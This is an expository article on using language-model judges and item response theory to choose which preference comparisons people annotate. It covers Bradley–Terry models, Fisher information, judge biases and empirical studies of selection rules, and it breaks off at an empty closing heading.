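# Using model judges to choose which comparisons people should annotate

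## Preference comparisons treated as test items

Preference labels are human judgments about which of two machine-written answers is better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, collect these labels in bulk because almost anyone can say which of two answers they would rather have received, even though for most requests nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from poor ones. Each label is collected on a comparison, which consists of a prompt and two candidate answers. Human reading is slow and costs money, and developers can generate far more comparisons than people will ever read, so they need a way to choose which ones to send to annotators.

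One proposal borrows from adaptive educational tests, which give each student only the questions likely to reveal the most about that student. It treats each comparison as a test question. Language models acting as judges answer first, and people then label the comparisons that look informative. A developer could instead choose comparisons at random, or sample them with known probabilities and combine the human labels with the judges' ratings. How well the proposal can work depends on how closely comparisons resemble test questions, and they resemble them less closely than their shared formulas imply.

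### Collecting labels, and what they are for

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a small project, studied whether people prefer answers that draw on what an assistant remembers about them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for study volunteers, and paid them $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour. Participants saw two answers side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". A language model had selected the pairs to show from each participant's pool of 100 candidates, keeping the 15 with the most substantial differences.

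Of 972 first-time judgments, the researchers discarded 151 for failed attention checks and similar problems, and 148 of the remaining 821 were ties. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of their comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The team therefore trained and tested its model on the clear preferences alone, which left 291 pairs. The 87 participants whose answers were kept earned about $7 each, or about $600 in total. Before any fees, this is 74 cents for each retained label and a little over $2 for each clear one. A chapter on preference data in a book from the publisher Manning lists cost and operational complexity as one of two main challenges in the field. The other is that the responses being compared should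 come from the model in training, so labels go out of date as the model changes.

People put the labels to four uses. The best known is training a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score answers and whose scores are then used to train other models. In the memory project, the reward model predicted the choices of participants it had never seen 72.8% of the time. The same labels can also check a judge, a language model asked to rate answers or pick the better one. An off-the-shelf judge agreed with the participants in 59.6% of cases, close to the rate from always guessing the more common choice, and it favoured the memory-based answers much more often than they did. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures for such checks: correlations, percentage agreement, and coefficients such as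 Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance.

Preference labels are also used to rank whole systems. On the public website Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model joins the leaderboard. The site may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores.

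The remaining use is to map where people differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and then released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons. They found that the usual collection method, in which one or several models each produce candidate answers independently, gives candidates too alike to expose people's differences. Their example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model only writes secular replies, no number of labels will reveal the difference. Which comparisons are informative depends on which of the four uses they serve. A comparison that offers both replies is valuable for mapping values, but it may be worth very little for deciding which of two systems is better overall,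 since the vote will mostly reflect who happened to be voting.

### From Bradley–Terry to item response models

Most of this work rests on one formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Give every object i a number uᵢ, its utility. The probability that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

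The model predicts a preference probability of 0.5 when utilities are equal, 0.73 when they differ by 1 and 0.88 when they differ by 2. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding ten to every utility changes none of them, and the scale has no natural zero. To produce a ranking, the model assigns utilities to the systems being compared. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the Arena leaderboard, implements this model. In a reward model, the utility is a function of the prompt and the answer, so the fitted model can score answers that no person has read.

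The formula forces all objects into a single order, so it cannot represent circular preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors. It also gives each answer the same utility for everyone. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that reward modelling of this sort implicitly treats disagreement between people's labels as noise around one true preference.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain each response by a trait of the respondent and parameters of the item. Its simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability that a student of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b:

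P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

This is Bradley–Terry with the student playing against the question. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty is the point on the trait scale at which a respondent is equally likely to answer either way. Its discrimination is how sharply the probability of a given answer changes as the trait moves past that point. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which covers school mathematics, students above the difficulty of a highly discriminating problem almost always solve it, and students below it almost always fail. Strong and weak students get similar results on a problem with low discrimination, often because of guessing or ambiguous wording.

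From these two parameters follows the quantity that adaptive testing runs on. Fisher information measures how much one response is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. For a yes-or-no response it equals the squared slope of the probability curve divided by P(1−P), the variance of the response. The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1−P), so the information comes out as

I = a²P(1−P).

The factor P(1−P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at P = 0.5. At that point, an item with a = 2 carries information of 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, and one with a = 0.5 carries 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. Information adds up across responses, and the standard error of the estimated trait is one over the square root of the total. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 therefore takes a total of 16, which means 16 responses to items with a = 2 or 256 responses to items with a = 0.5, if P = 0.5 for every response.

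"Well-placed" matters a great deal here, because a sharp item is informative only over a short stretch of the scale:

| Distance between θ and b | P, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | P, a = 0.5 | Information, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.420 | 0.62 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.071 | 0.73 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.037 |

At a distance of 3, the less discriminating item is nearly four times as informative as the more discriminating one. Choosing items for their discrimination therefore also requires a decent estimate of their difficulty, and a bad estimate does the most damage for the most discriminating items.

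### The adaptive testing loop and its costly step

An adaptive test begins with calibration, in which many respondents answer every item in a bank and a statistician estimates each item's parameters from the answers. The program then starts with a guess about a new test taker's trait. It picks an item that is highly informative at that guess, records the response, and updates the guess and its standard error, repeating these steps until the standard error falls below a set threshold.

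The method already shortens the benchmarks on which developers test language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system built from the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS follows this loop, but it picks at random from the five most informative items to avoid relying on one type of question, and its statistical model adds a third parameter for lucky guesses. It gives each model between 30 and 500 items. The paper reports using up to 90% fewer items, and the reduction was even larger on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 questions. There, 41 items estimated a model's ability with an average error of 0.157, against 0.240 for 100 items drawn at random. When ability is converted to the percentage of questions answered correctly, ATLAS is only slightly more accurate (an error of 2.0 points against 2.4), and on the TruthfulQA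 benchmark the random draw was slightly closer. But ATLAS used only 41 or 48 items, while the random draw used 100.

Calibration can offset the savings from adaptive testing. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to graded scores, including ratings by judges. Using 2% of the items, they matched the full ranking of models better than random sampling did. That figure excludes the one-time work of calibration, which the method makes up for only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions. In slides on the same project, Truong and colleagues note that the work of calibration grows in proportion to the number of items, and they propose training a network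 to predict difficulty from a question's text instead.

Estimating item parameters is affordable when the respondents are language models, because their answers are cheap to collect and leaderboards have often stored them already. Human responses are more expensive. *FoundationalASSIST* estimated its item parameters from 1.7 million student responses, an average of more than 600 per item, and excluded items with fewer than 50. With a minimum of 50 labels per comparison, a developer with a pool of 10,000 comparisons would need 500,000 labels, costing about $370,000 at the 74 cents per label given above, before knowing which comparisons were worth labeling.

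An exam board recovers the cost of calibrating its items because it reuses the same bank with successive cohorts of students. A developer training a reward model has no later cohort to label the same comparisons, and once a comparison has 50 labels, there is little reason to buy another. Training will also soon change the model that produced the answers in the bank. This makes pre-calibration appealing, which means estimating an item's parameters before any person has answered it, using model judges in place of the calibration sample.

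### Who is taking the test?

In a school test, the student is the test-taker and each question is an item. In a preference comparison, a system writes an answer, an annotator reads it and a judge may rate it, and any of the three can be treated as the test-taker. That choice changes what every parameter means, although the formulas stay the same.

The system being rated can be treated as the test-taker. Each item is then a prompt with a fixed opposing answer, and the system "passes" when the annotator prefers its answer. Difficulty is the quality of the opposing answer, so the word keeps its ordinary meaning. If all items discriminate equally, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the most informative opponents are near equals. This setup suits leaderboards, but every new system writes a new answer, so the annotator sees a new pair and only the opposing answer carries over. Choi and colleagues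 use a similar setup to examine judges. The rated text is the test-taker, with its quality as θ, and the items are four wordings of the judge's instructions (the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms). If the wordings measure quality differently, the judge is unreliable, however well it agrees with people.

Political scientists have already worked out the case where the annotator is the test taker. They fit item response models to votes in parliaments, where the legislator is the respondent, the bill is the item and there is no correct vote. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) places a legislator at a point θ on a policy scale and the outcomes of a yes and a no vote at two other points. The appeal of each outcome is minus its squared distance from θ, plus random noise. Subtracting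 one appeal from the other cancels the θ² terms and leaves exactly the two-parameter model. Discrimination is twice the gap between the two outcomes divided by the scale of the noise, and difficulty is the midpoint between them.

Carry this over to answers on a scale of taste from terse to expansive, with the average reader at 0 and noise of scale 1. Answers at −0.5 and +0.5 make a comparison with a = 2 and b = 0. The average reader is torn. Answers at 1.5 and 2.5 make one with a = 2 and b = 2, a "difficult" item by the formula, and yet the average reader chooses the shorter answer 98% of the time without a second thought. High difficulty here means only that it takes an unusual taste to choose the longer answer. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, call the parameters "polarity" and "popularity" and consider those names more accurate than discrimination and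 difficulty. (Their popularity is the model's intercept; the point where a bill divides the legislators depends on both parameters.)

The sign of the discrimination also loses the meaning it has in exams. An exam question with negative discrimination, which weak students answer better than strong ones, is defective, and Balkır and colleagues remove such items from their bank. In a preference comparison, swapping the labels A and B flips the sign and changes nothing else, so a filter that removes items with negative discrimination would delete good comparisons.

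A single scale may not capture tastes, either. The standard model fitted 98% of the votes in the US House of 2009–2010, but only 80% of votes by Ron Paul, a Republican who broke with his party on foreign policy. Annotators differed in a similar way in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). One favoured the output of reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most dimensions of quality, while another preferred the non-reasoning versions and chose the reasoning models in only 36.7% of overall verdicts. The annotators weighted the dimensions differently, and this became visible because the competing models were close in quality.

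Model judges can also be the test takers. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models grade students' short science answers. They treated each answer as an item and counted a grade as correct if it matched the experts' label. Difficulty here means how readily language models depart from experts. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, the most robust of the graders examined in detail matched the experts 16.6% of the time. The team used a one-parameter model because estimating a discrimination for every answer would have added too many parameters. Even so, the difficulty estimates were noisier than the ability estimates. Difficulties estimated from two halves of the graders correlated at 0.79, while abilities estimated from two halves of the items correlated above 0.99. A developer who estimates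 both difficulty and discrimination from a handful of judges should expect less reliable results.

The judge reading also requires an answer key, which a preference comparison lacks. Cong and colleagues could mark the graders against expert labels. In pre-calibration, no person has answered yet, so the developer can't mark the judges and can record only whether each one picked A or B. Fitting an item response model to those picks puts the judges in the annotators' place. The trait it estimates is whatever dimension best separates the judges, and a comparison with high discrimination splits them along that dimension. The dimension could be quality, but it could as easily be a bias toward long answers that some of the judges share.

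### Two ways to get an even split

Without a key, the most visible sign that a comparison is close is that respondents divide evenly. Information peaks at P = 0.5, but an even split does not guarantee that a comparison is informative, because in the two-parameter formula P equals 0.5 whenever either factor of a(θ − b) is zero. If θ = b, the two answers are equally good for that respondent, though they may differ a great deal. If a = 0, the respondent's trait has no effect on the choice, so P is 0.5 for everyone. In the voting model, a shrinks towards zero when the two options are nearly identical or when noise, perhaps from a muddled prompt or hurried annotators, is much larger than the difference between them.

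Suppose 100 people label two comparisons, and fifty of them have θ = −1 and fifty have θ = +1. On the first comparison, with a = 2 and b = 0, about 6 people in the θ = −1 group and 44 in the θ = +1 group choose answer A. On the second, with a = 0, about 25 in each group do. Both comparisons split about 50 to 50, but the first gives information of 1.0 about a person's taste at the cut point (θ = 0), while the second gives none.

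Near-zero discrimination occurs in real data. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a study of how human AI-generated music sounds to listeners, fitted the two-parameter model to pairs of tracks and found mean discriminations of 0.016 for random pairs and 0.024 for similar ones. Even at P = 0.5, an item with a = 0.024 carries information of only about 0.00014. An item with a = 2 would carry about 7,000 times as much at the same P. The researchers used a different kind of model for their main analysis. Near-zero discrimination also makes difficulty estimates unstable. Software often fits the curve as an intercept plus a slope times θ and recovers difficulty as minus the intercept over the slope. An intercept of 0.1 gives a difficulty of −0.05 when the slope is 2 and of −5 when the slope is 0.02. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this instability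 in a widely used question benchmark, where a single poorly identified item can dominate a subject's average.

A close comparison can also be uninformative when the target is a reward model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the information from one pair as P(1−P) multiplied by the outer product x xᵀ, where x is the difference between the two answers' features. Here x plays the same role as discrimination in the item response formula. If the two answers are identical, P(1−P) is at its maximum but x is zero, so the label provides no information. The slides recommend looking for pairs on which the model is uncertain but a person can give a clear answer.

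Distinguishing the two kinds of even split requires more data than the vote count. If the same people also label other comparisons, their other choices show whether the A voters and the B voters differ in some consistent way. Asking the same person twice also helps, because a choice that flips after three days suggests noise. Both methods require extra labels on comparisons that already have some. Community Alignment was built with such overlap, and at least ten annotators labelled each of 2,582 of its answer sets. A dataset with only one label per comparison, from people who label no other comparisons in common, cannot separate the two cases at any size.

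## The case for letting model judges choose

A developer with 10,000 comparisons and money for 2,000 labels must leave 8,000 unlabelled, whatever the selection method. Model judges can evaluate all 10,000 and select the ones for people to label. Because people still decide which answer is better, a bad selection wastes one label but doesn't put a wrong preference into the training data.

Choosing comparisons for people to annotate demands much less of a judge than annotating them. The off-the-shelf judge in the memory project agreed with participants only 59.6% of the time, too rarely to replace human annotators. It might still be good at selecting comparisons if it is least confident about those where a human label adds most. There is some evidence that judges are less confident where people disagree more. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two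 of the researchers chose the same answer 55% of the time on the comparisons where the judge was least confident, and 82% of the time where it was most confident.

Telling a real split in taste from collective guessing also requires respondents who have answered many of the same comparisons. Human data usually lack this overlap because it is too expensive to collect, but every model judge can answer every comparison. If the judges' choices vary from one comparison to the next roughly as people's do, the developer can estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each comparison in the pool before paying for any human labels.

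### From a pool of pairs to a batch of labels

The developer first generates several times as many candidate pairs as people will label. The labeled pairs all come from this pool, so if its answers are nearly identical, the comparisons will be uninformative however good the later steps are.

Each judge then reads every pair twice, once in each order, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two readings. If p is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and q the probability that it prefers B when B comes first, the corrected probability for A is

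½(p + 1 − q).

If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and gives B 0.7 when B comes first, averaging the two orders gives A 0.6. This reveals a slight preference for A that was hidden by a strong bias toward whichever option comes first. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a cruder rule, which keeps the verdict if the two orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. Averaging is better for selecting comparisons, because the random pick records an uncertain judgment as an ordinary vote. But averaging requires probabilities, which Qian and colleagues compute from the models' raw output scores. Closed models do not expose these scores, so their panel consists of open-weight models.

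The next method is the item model, which treats the judges as respondents and the comparisons as items. Its main advantage over simpler measures of doubt is that it can distinguish a comparison that divides the judges consistently from one on which they are all guessing. If five judges at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on the fitted scale prefer A with probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, the comparison has a discrimination of 2. If all five prefer A with probability 0.50, the discrimination is 0, although the panel average is 0.50 in both cases.

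The developer can now rank the pool by information, a²P(1−P). P depends on θ, and the relevant θ is that of the people who will label the comparisons. Nobody yet knows where they fall on a scale built from judges' choices. The obvious guess is the middle of the panel, θ = 0. If people are actually at θ = 1, a comparison with a = 2 and b = 0 yields information of 0.42 instead of the expected 1.00, and one with a = 2 and b = 1 yields 1.00 instead of 0.42. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes the same dependence on θ in tests of language models.

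Annotators label the top-ranked comparisons, and the developer uses their labels to re-estimate where people sit on the scale and correct the item parameters where the judges were misleading. The developer then ranks the remaining pool again and sends annotators another batch. *DIAL* (2026) works out the statistics of a related final step. It treats people's scores for the answers as a weighted mixture of a few patterns learned from the judges, so human labels only have to determine the weights. With five patterns, this takes at least five well-chosen human comparisons, and many answers need never be shown to a person. This large reduction in labeling depends entirely on people's preferences lying within the judges' patterns.

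### An early version that looked for clear winners

Selective labelling of this kind predates the item-response proposal. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) wanted to use fewer human judgments to find the better of two models, and they saw ties as the main source of wasted judgments. They drew 100 prompts from each of several datasets, from small talk to deliberately misleading questions, and collected answers from six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Up to ten annotators judged the pairs in each contest and agreed about 70% of the time.

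No judge read the answers. The researchers took the probability that each model had assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in its own answer, and scaled each list of probabilities to sum to one. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢᴬ log(pᵢᴬ / pᵢᴮ).

Pairs with a high KL divergence were ranked first. Between two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, the top fifth of the ranking contained 54.6% fewer ties than a random fifth. This is the "up to 54%" in the paper's abstract, and it comes from the most favourable of four contests. Between two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4%. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, the KL ranking produced 1.4% more ties than random selection, although a related measure, cross-entropy, produced 9.9% fewer. Boubdir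 and colleagues point out that models from different families tie less often to begin with, so there are fewer ties to avoid.

They also tracked Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. With 30% of the labels collected in random order, the ratings put the wrong model ahead in both same-family contests, while ordering by either measure put the right one ahead from the early stages. The Dolly result is weak evidence, because the final ratings were 1,403 and 1,397, and by the Elo formula the better model would win only about 51% of the time.

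Ranking by KL divergence favours comparisons where annotators readily name a winner, while ranking by information favours contested ones. Both rules avoid pairs of near-identical answers, which have a discrimination close to zero. They differ on pairs whose answers are very different but where nearly everyone prefers the same one. The KL rule ranks these pairs near the top, while the information formula ranks them near the bottom because P(1−P) is small. The 54% figure is therefore evidence that a cheap automatic measure can help choose what people annotate, but it doesn't show whether contested comparisons are worth seeking out.

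Ties also help show how far apart two models are. If model A wins 30 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 50, it scores 55% if ties count as half a win, but 60% if ties are dropped. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-representing pronounced differences, and recommend using their ranking to set priorities within a budget, not to exclude prompts.

### Choosing which translations people score

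Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested a wider range of selection rules, including one built on item response theory. They mainly used existing human scores for nine language pairs from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition in which people score the output of a dozen or more systems. They kept between 5% and 50% of the source texts and checked how well the ranking of systems on those texts matched the ranking on the full set.

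They measured the match by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives a p-value for the claim that one is better than the other, once on the subset and once on the full set. The pair scores 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so values of 0.10 and 0.02 give 0.92. The final figure is the average over all pairs. To score well, a subset therefore has to reproduce both the order of the systems and the confidence in that order.

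An automatic metric, MetricX-23, scored every translation, and the selection rules worked from there:

- The average rule picks source texts on which the systems score worst.
- The variance rule picks texts on which the systems' scores differ most.
- The consistency rule picks texts that rank the systems in nearly the same order as the whole set does.
- The diversity rule ignores the metric and picks texts whose translations are least alike.
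- The item-response rule fits a curve with a difficulty, a discrimination and an upper limit for each text, then picks texts with the highest product of difficulty and discrimination.

The item-response rule treats the translation systems as respondents and their metric scores as answers. The table shows how much data each rule needed to match random selection, as a percentage of the data random selection used. The last two columns come from a second study, on news summaries.

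| Selection rule | Translation | Translation, from source text only | Summaries, people as final evaluators | Summaries, LLM judge as final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score | 85.0% | 106.9% | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| Variance | 81.0% | 97.2% | 82.8% | 84.7% |
| Consistency | 71.4% | 90.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 78.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Difficulty × discrimination | 87.2% | 91.5% | 99.5% | 78.6% |

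On translation, all five rules saved labels, and the item-response rule saved the least. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% for random selection to 93.4% for consistency. These gains look small next to the savings in labels because accuracy rises slowly as data are added. The rules still beat random selection when the team took an equal number of texts from each subject area (92.4–93.2% against 91.3%) and when it selected whole documents (89.3–90.5% against 87.2%). Random selection won some individual contests, such as English to Chinese in 2024.

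The item-response results are the closest available evidence on the proposal's criterion, and they support it only weakly. Selecting by difficulty alone reached 89.0% and by discrimination alone 88.7%, both worse than random selection. Their product reached 92.6%, and Fisher information, the quantity that adaptive testing uses, reached 92.5%. Grouping the source texts by topic and taking one from each group reached 92.3% without using any scores. The product would not make sense for preference comparisons, because swapping the labels A and B reverses the sign of the discrimination and therefore of the product. Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so the swap does not change it.

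The other rules also work differently when an item has only two answers. The consistency rule needs a full ranking of systems on each text, but a comparison includes only two. The variance of two scores is a quarter of their squared difference, so the variance rule would pick the pairs with the widest score gap, much like the pairs with clear winners that Boubdir and colleagues sought.

Zouhar and colleagues repeated the test with 25 metrics and found that the subsets generally improved as a metric's agreement with people rose. BLEU and chrF, which count words or characters shared with a reference translation, selected items no better than chance, and sometimes worse. BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model but has never been trained on human scores, was good enough to help. The team also built subsets step by step using the human scores, and these reached 97–98%, while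 the same procedure with MetricX-23 scores reached only about 92%. These results qualify the claim that judges need to be right only about which items are informative, because identifying the items that are informative to people depended heavily on scoring them as people do.

The source-only versions are for organisers who must choose texts before any system has translated them. The equivalent for preference data would be choosing prompts before generating answers. The researchers trained a network on earlier competitions to predict each rule's value from the source text. Diversity kept most of its saving, but the average rule became worse than random selection. They also tried an "artificial crowd", in which four systems translate everything and stand in for the rest. The results were similar, at 91.9–92.6% against 91.8% for random selection. Under the average rule, systems in the crowd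 are at a disadvantage if they later compete, because the selected texts are the ones they found hard. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) instead uses source-only estimates to build translation tests that are as hard as possible, and measures success by how far human scores fall.

Texts also vary in how long they take to annotate. In one WMT dataset, short items took annotators under ten seconds and long ones more than three minutes, and texts that were hard for the systems tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.33). When the team fixed the total annotation time, estimated from text length, instead of the number of texts, random selection rose to 93.9% and the five rules to between 94.4% and 94.8%. This change improved random selection by 2.3 points, more than the best rule's 1.8-point lead when the number of texts was fixed.

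All five rules also distort absolute scores. The average error in a system's score was 0.008 with random selection and between 0.028 and 0.055 with the five rules. The ranking of systems can still be correct, because every system is scored on the same unusual texts, but the scores don't reliably estimate how good each system is.

These percentages determine how cheap the judges must be for selection to save money. At the memory project's 74 cents a label, 2,000 labels cost $1,480. If the savings on translation carried over, the consistency rule would save about $420 and the item-response rule about $190. Five judges reading 10,000 pairs in both orders perform 100,000 readings, so each reading would have to cost less than 0.42 cents with the consistency rule and 0.19 cents with the item-response rule. Selection would save money much more easily with expert annotators, who cost many times more.

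### A saving that people did not reproduce

For summaries, Zouhar and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with machine-written summaries that people had scored for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. The metric here was G-Eval, which prompts a language model to do the scoring. The item-response rule needed 78.6% of the data when G-Eval was also the final evaluator, but 99.5% when people were.

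The first figure is partly circular. The item model used G-Eval's scores to pick articles on which those scores separate the systems well, and the target was the ranking from G-Eval's scores on all 100 articles. If G-Eval favours a certain style of summary, the item model will pick articles where that style shows, and the subset will reproduce a ranking shaped by the same preference. This agreement counts as success even if no person shares the preference. With people as the evaluators, the preference no longer helps, and the saving shrinks to half a percent.

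Circularity explains only part of the table. The consistency rule used the same G-Eval scores, yet it did better against people (70.6%) than against G-Eval (87.5%). With only 100 articles, chance probably accounts for some of this. The item-response rule's 99.5% is also an average over mixed results. In soft pairwise accuracy, the rule beat random selection on fluency (93.1% against 90.2%) and narrowly on consistency and coherence, but lost on relevance (93.3% against 94.0%) and on the total of the four scores (94.5% against 95.5%). Item-response selection may still work with human evaluators, but checking it only against the judges that did the selecting is not enough, because a developer who did so here would have reported a saving of a fifth.

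### Few respondents, and much alike

In those experiments the respondents were competing systems, of which WMT has a dozen or more per language pair. Pre-calibration puts judges in their place, and a typical panel has five to nine. Discrimination is the slope of a curve, and a slope fitted through so few points is uncertain. In the most favourable case, with the judges' positions known exactly and every P near 0.5, the standard error of an estimated discrimination from single A-or-B picks is

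2 / (s√n),

where n is the number of judges and s the standard deviation of their positions. Nine judges with s = 1 give a standard error of 0.67. A comparison with an estimated discrimination of 1 could then easily have a true value of 0.33 or 1.67. Information depends on the square, so at the same P the larger value carries 25 times as much information as the smaller.

Ranking makes this worse, because the top of the list fills up with comparisons whose discrimination the model has overestimated by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats language models as respondents to safety benchmarks, reports that plain two-parameter fits are usually unstable with the number of models available. It stabilises them with a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme estimates toward typical values. It then tests for luck by fitting the model to two separate halves of the respondents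 and checking whether the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half keep most of it in the other. A developer could run this check on a judge panel before buying any labels, although splitting nine judges leaves only four or five in each half.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* explains that querying the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its response but adds no independent respondent. The same is true of using a judge's probability instead of a single choice. Either way, the developer knows precisely how these nine judges respond but still has only nine cases from which to infer how anyone else would.

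Adding different judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

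k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. As k grows, the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The first five judges already supplied 1.96. On RewardBench, a test made of preference comparisons, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, where independent judges would almost never be.

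Kohli's figure describes majority voting, so it does not translate directly into a number of respondents for an item model. An item model can account for some shared error by rating the item as difficult, but this requires an answer key, which pre-calibration lacks. When all nine judges prefer the same answer for the same bad reason, the item model rates the comparison as easy and uninformative, and the pipeline does not select it. An item's slope is also hard to estimate from judges of similar ability, and the error rates of Kohli's nine ranged only from 28% to 36%. Developers can at least avoid drawing a panel from one company's models, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that the mix of model families changes which answer a panel prefers.

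There is a way round the shortage, at a price. A panel has few judges but many comparisons, so it is much easier to estimate a discrimination for each judge than for each comparison. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, fitted an item response model to ratings from five judges on as few as 50 texts and gave more weight to judges whose ratings tracked the estimated quality more sharply. On SummEval the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.545 with human ratings, against 0.518 for a plain average. Qian and colleagues do the same for comparisons by adding a parameter σₖ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

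P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)).

Here s is the quality of an answer, and a judge with a small σₖ makes choices that respond sharply to differences in quality. The model was fitted without human labels. Averaged over SummEval's four qualities, its correlation with human rankings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for the same model without σₖ and 0.452 for averaged probabilities.

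These models give better estimates of which answer the judges prefer. But neither includes a discrimination parameter for each comparison, so selection can depend only on how close the estimated qualities are. A pair of answers that divides people by taste can then receive the same score as a pair that is practically identical, and the reason for using an item model was to tell such pairs apart. Weighting also doesn't remove biases that the judges share. Qian and colleagues note that if most of a panel consistently likes long answers, no method can distinguish that majority from a correct one without human labels.

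### How steady the judges are

Even if the panel were large and varied enough, its readings would still have to stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Choi and colleagues tested this on seven models from four families, using their four wordings of the judge's instructions. They set two thresholds. First, among texts to which a judge gives the same rating, the spread of estimated quality should vary by no more than 10% from one wording to another. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect real differences between texts rather than estimation error.

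No judge met both thresholds on every criterion, and success on one criterion did not predict success on another. On HelpSteer-2, a dataset of rated answers made for training reward models, GPT-4o passed for helpfulness and verbosity but failed for correctness, coherence and complexity. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by 3% across wordings when rating helpfulness but by 108% when rating complexity. When judging whether a line of dialogue is understandable, all seven judges fell well short of the second threshold, reaching 34% to 53%. Judges of images were the most sensitive to wording, varying by 16% to 132%.

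Some of this can be fixed. In a follow-up on dialogue ratings, Choi and colleagues gave the judges a more detailed rubric, which cut GPT-4o's average variation across wordings from 23% to 12%. For the three criteria originally rated on a three-point scale, switching to five points raised GPT-4o's average share of real variance from 71% to 92%. Asking the judges to reason step by step helped most of them but doubled GPT-4o-mini's variation. Newer models have since replaced all seven judges, so checking each judge on each criterion matters more than these individual scores.

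Choi and colleagues tested only ratings of single texts and left pairwise choices to later work. The problem may well be more serious for pairwise choices, because a small change in a judge's assessment can reverse the verdict only when the two answers are close in quality, and an information ranking favors close pairs. A typo in the instructions could then change which comparisons people see.

### The loop that nobody seems to have run

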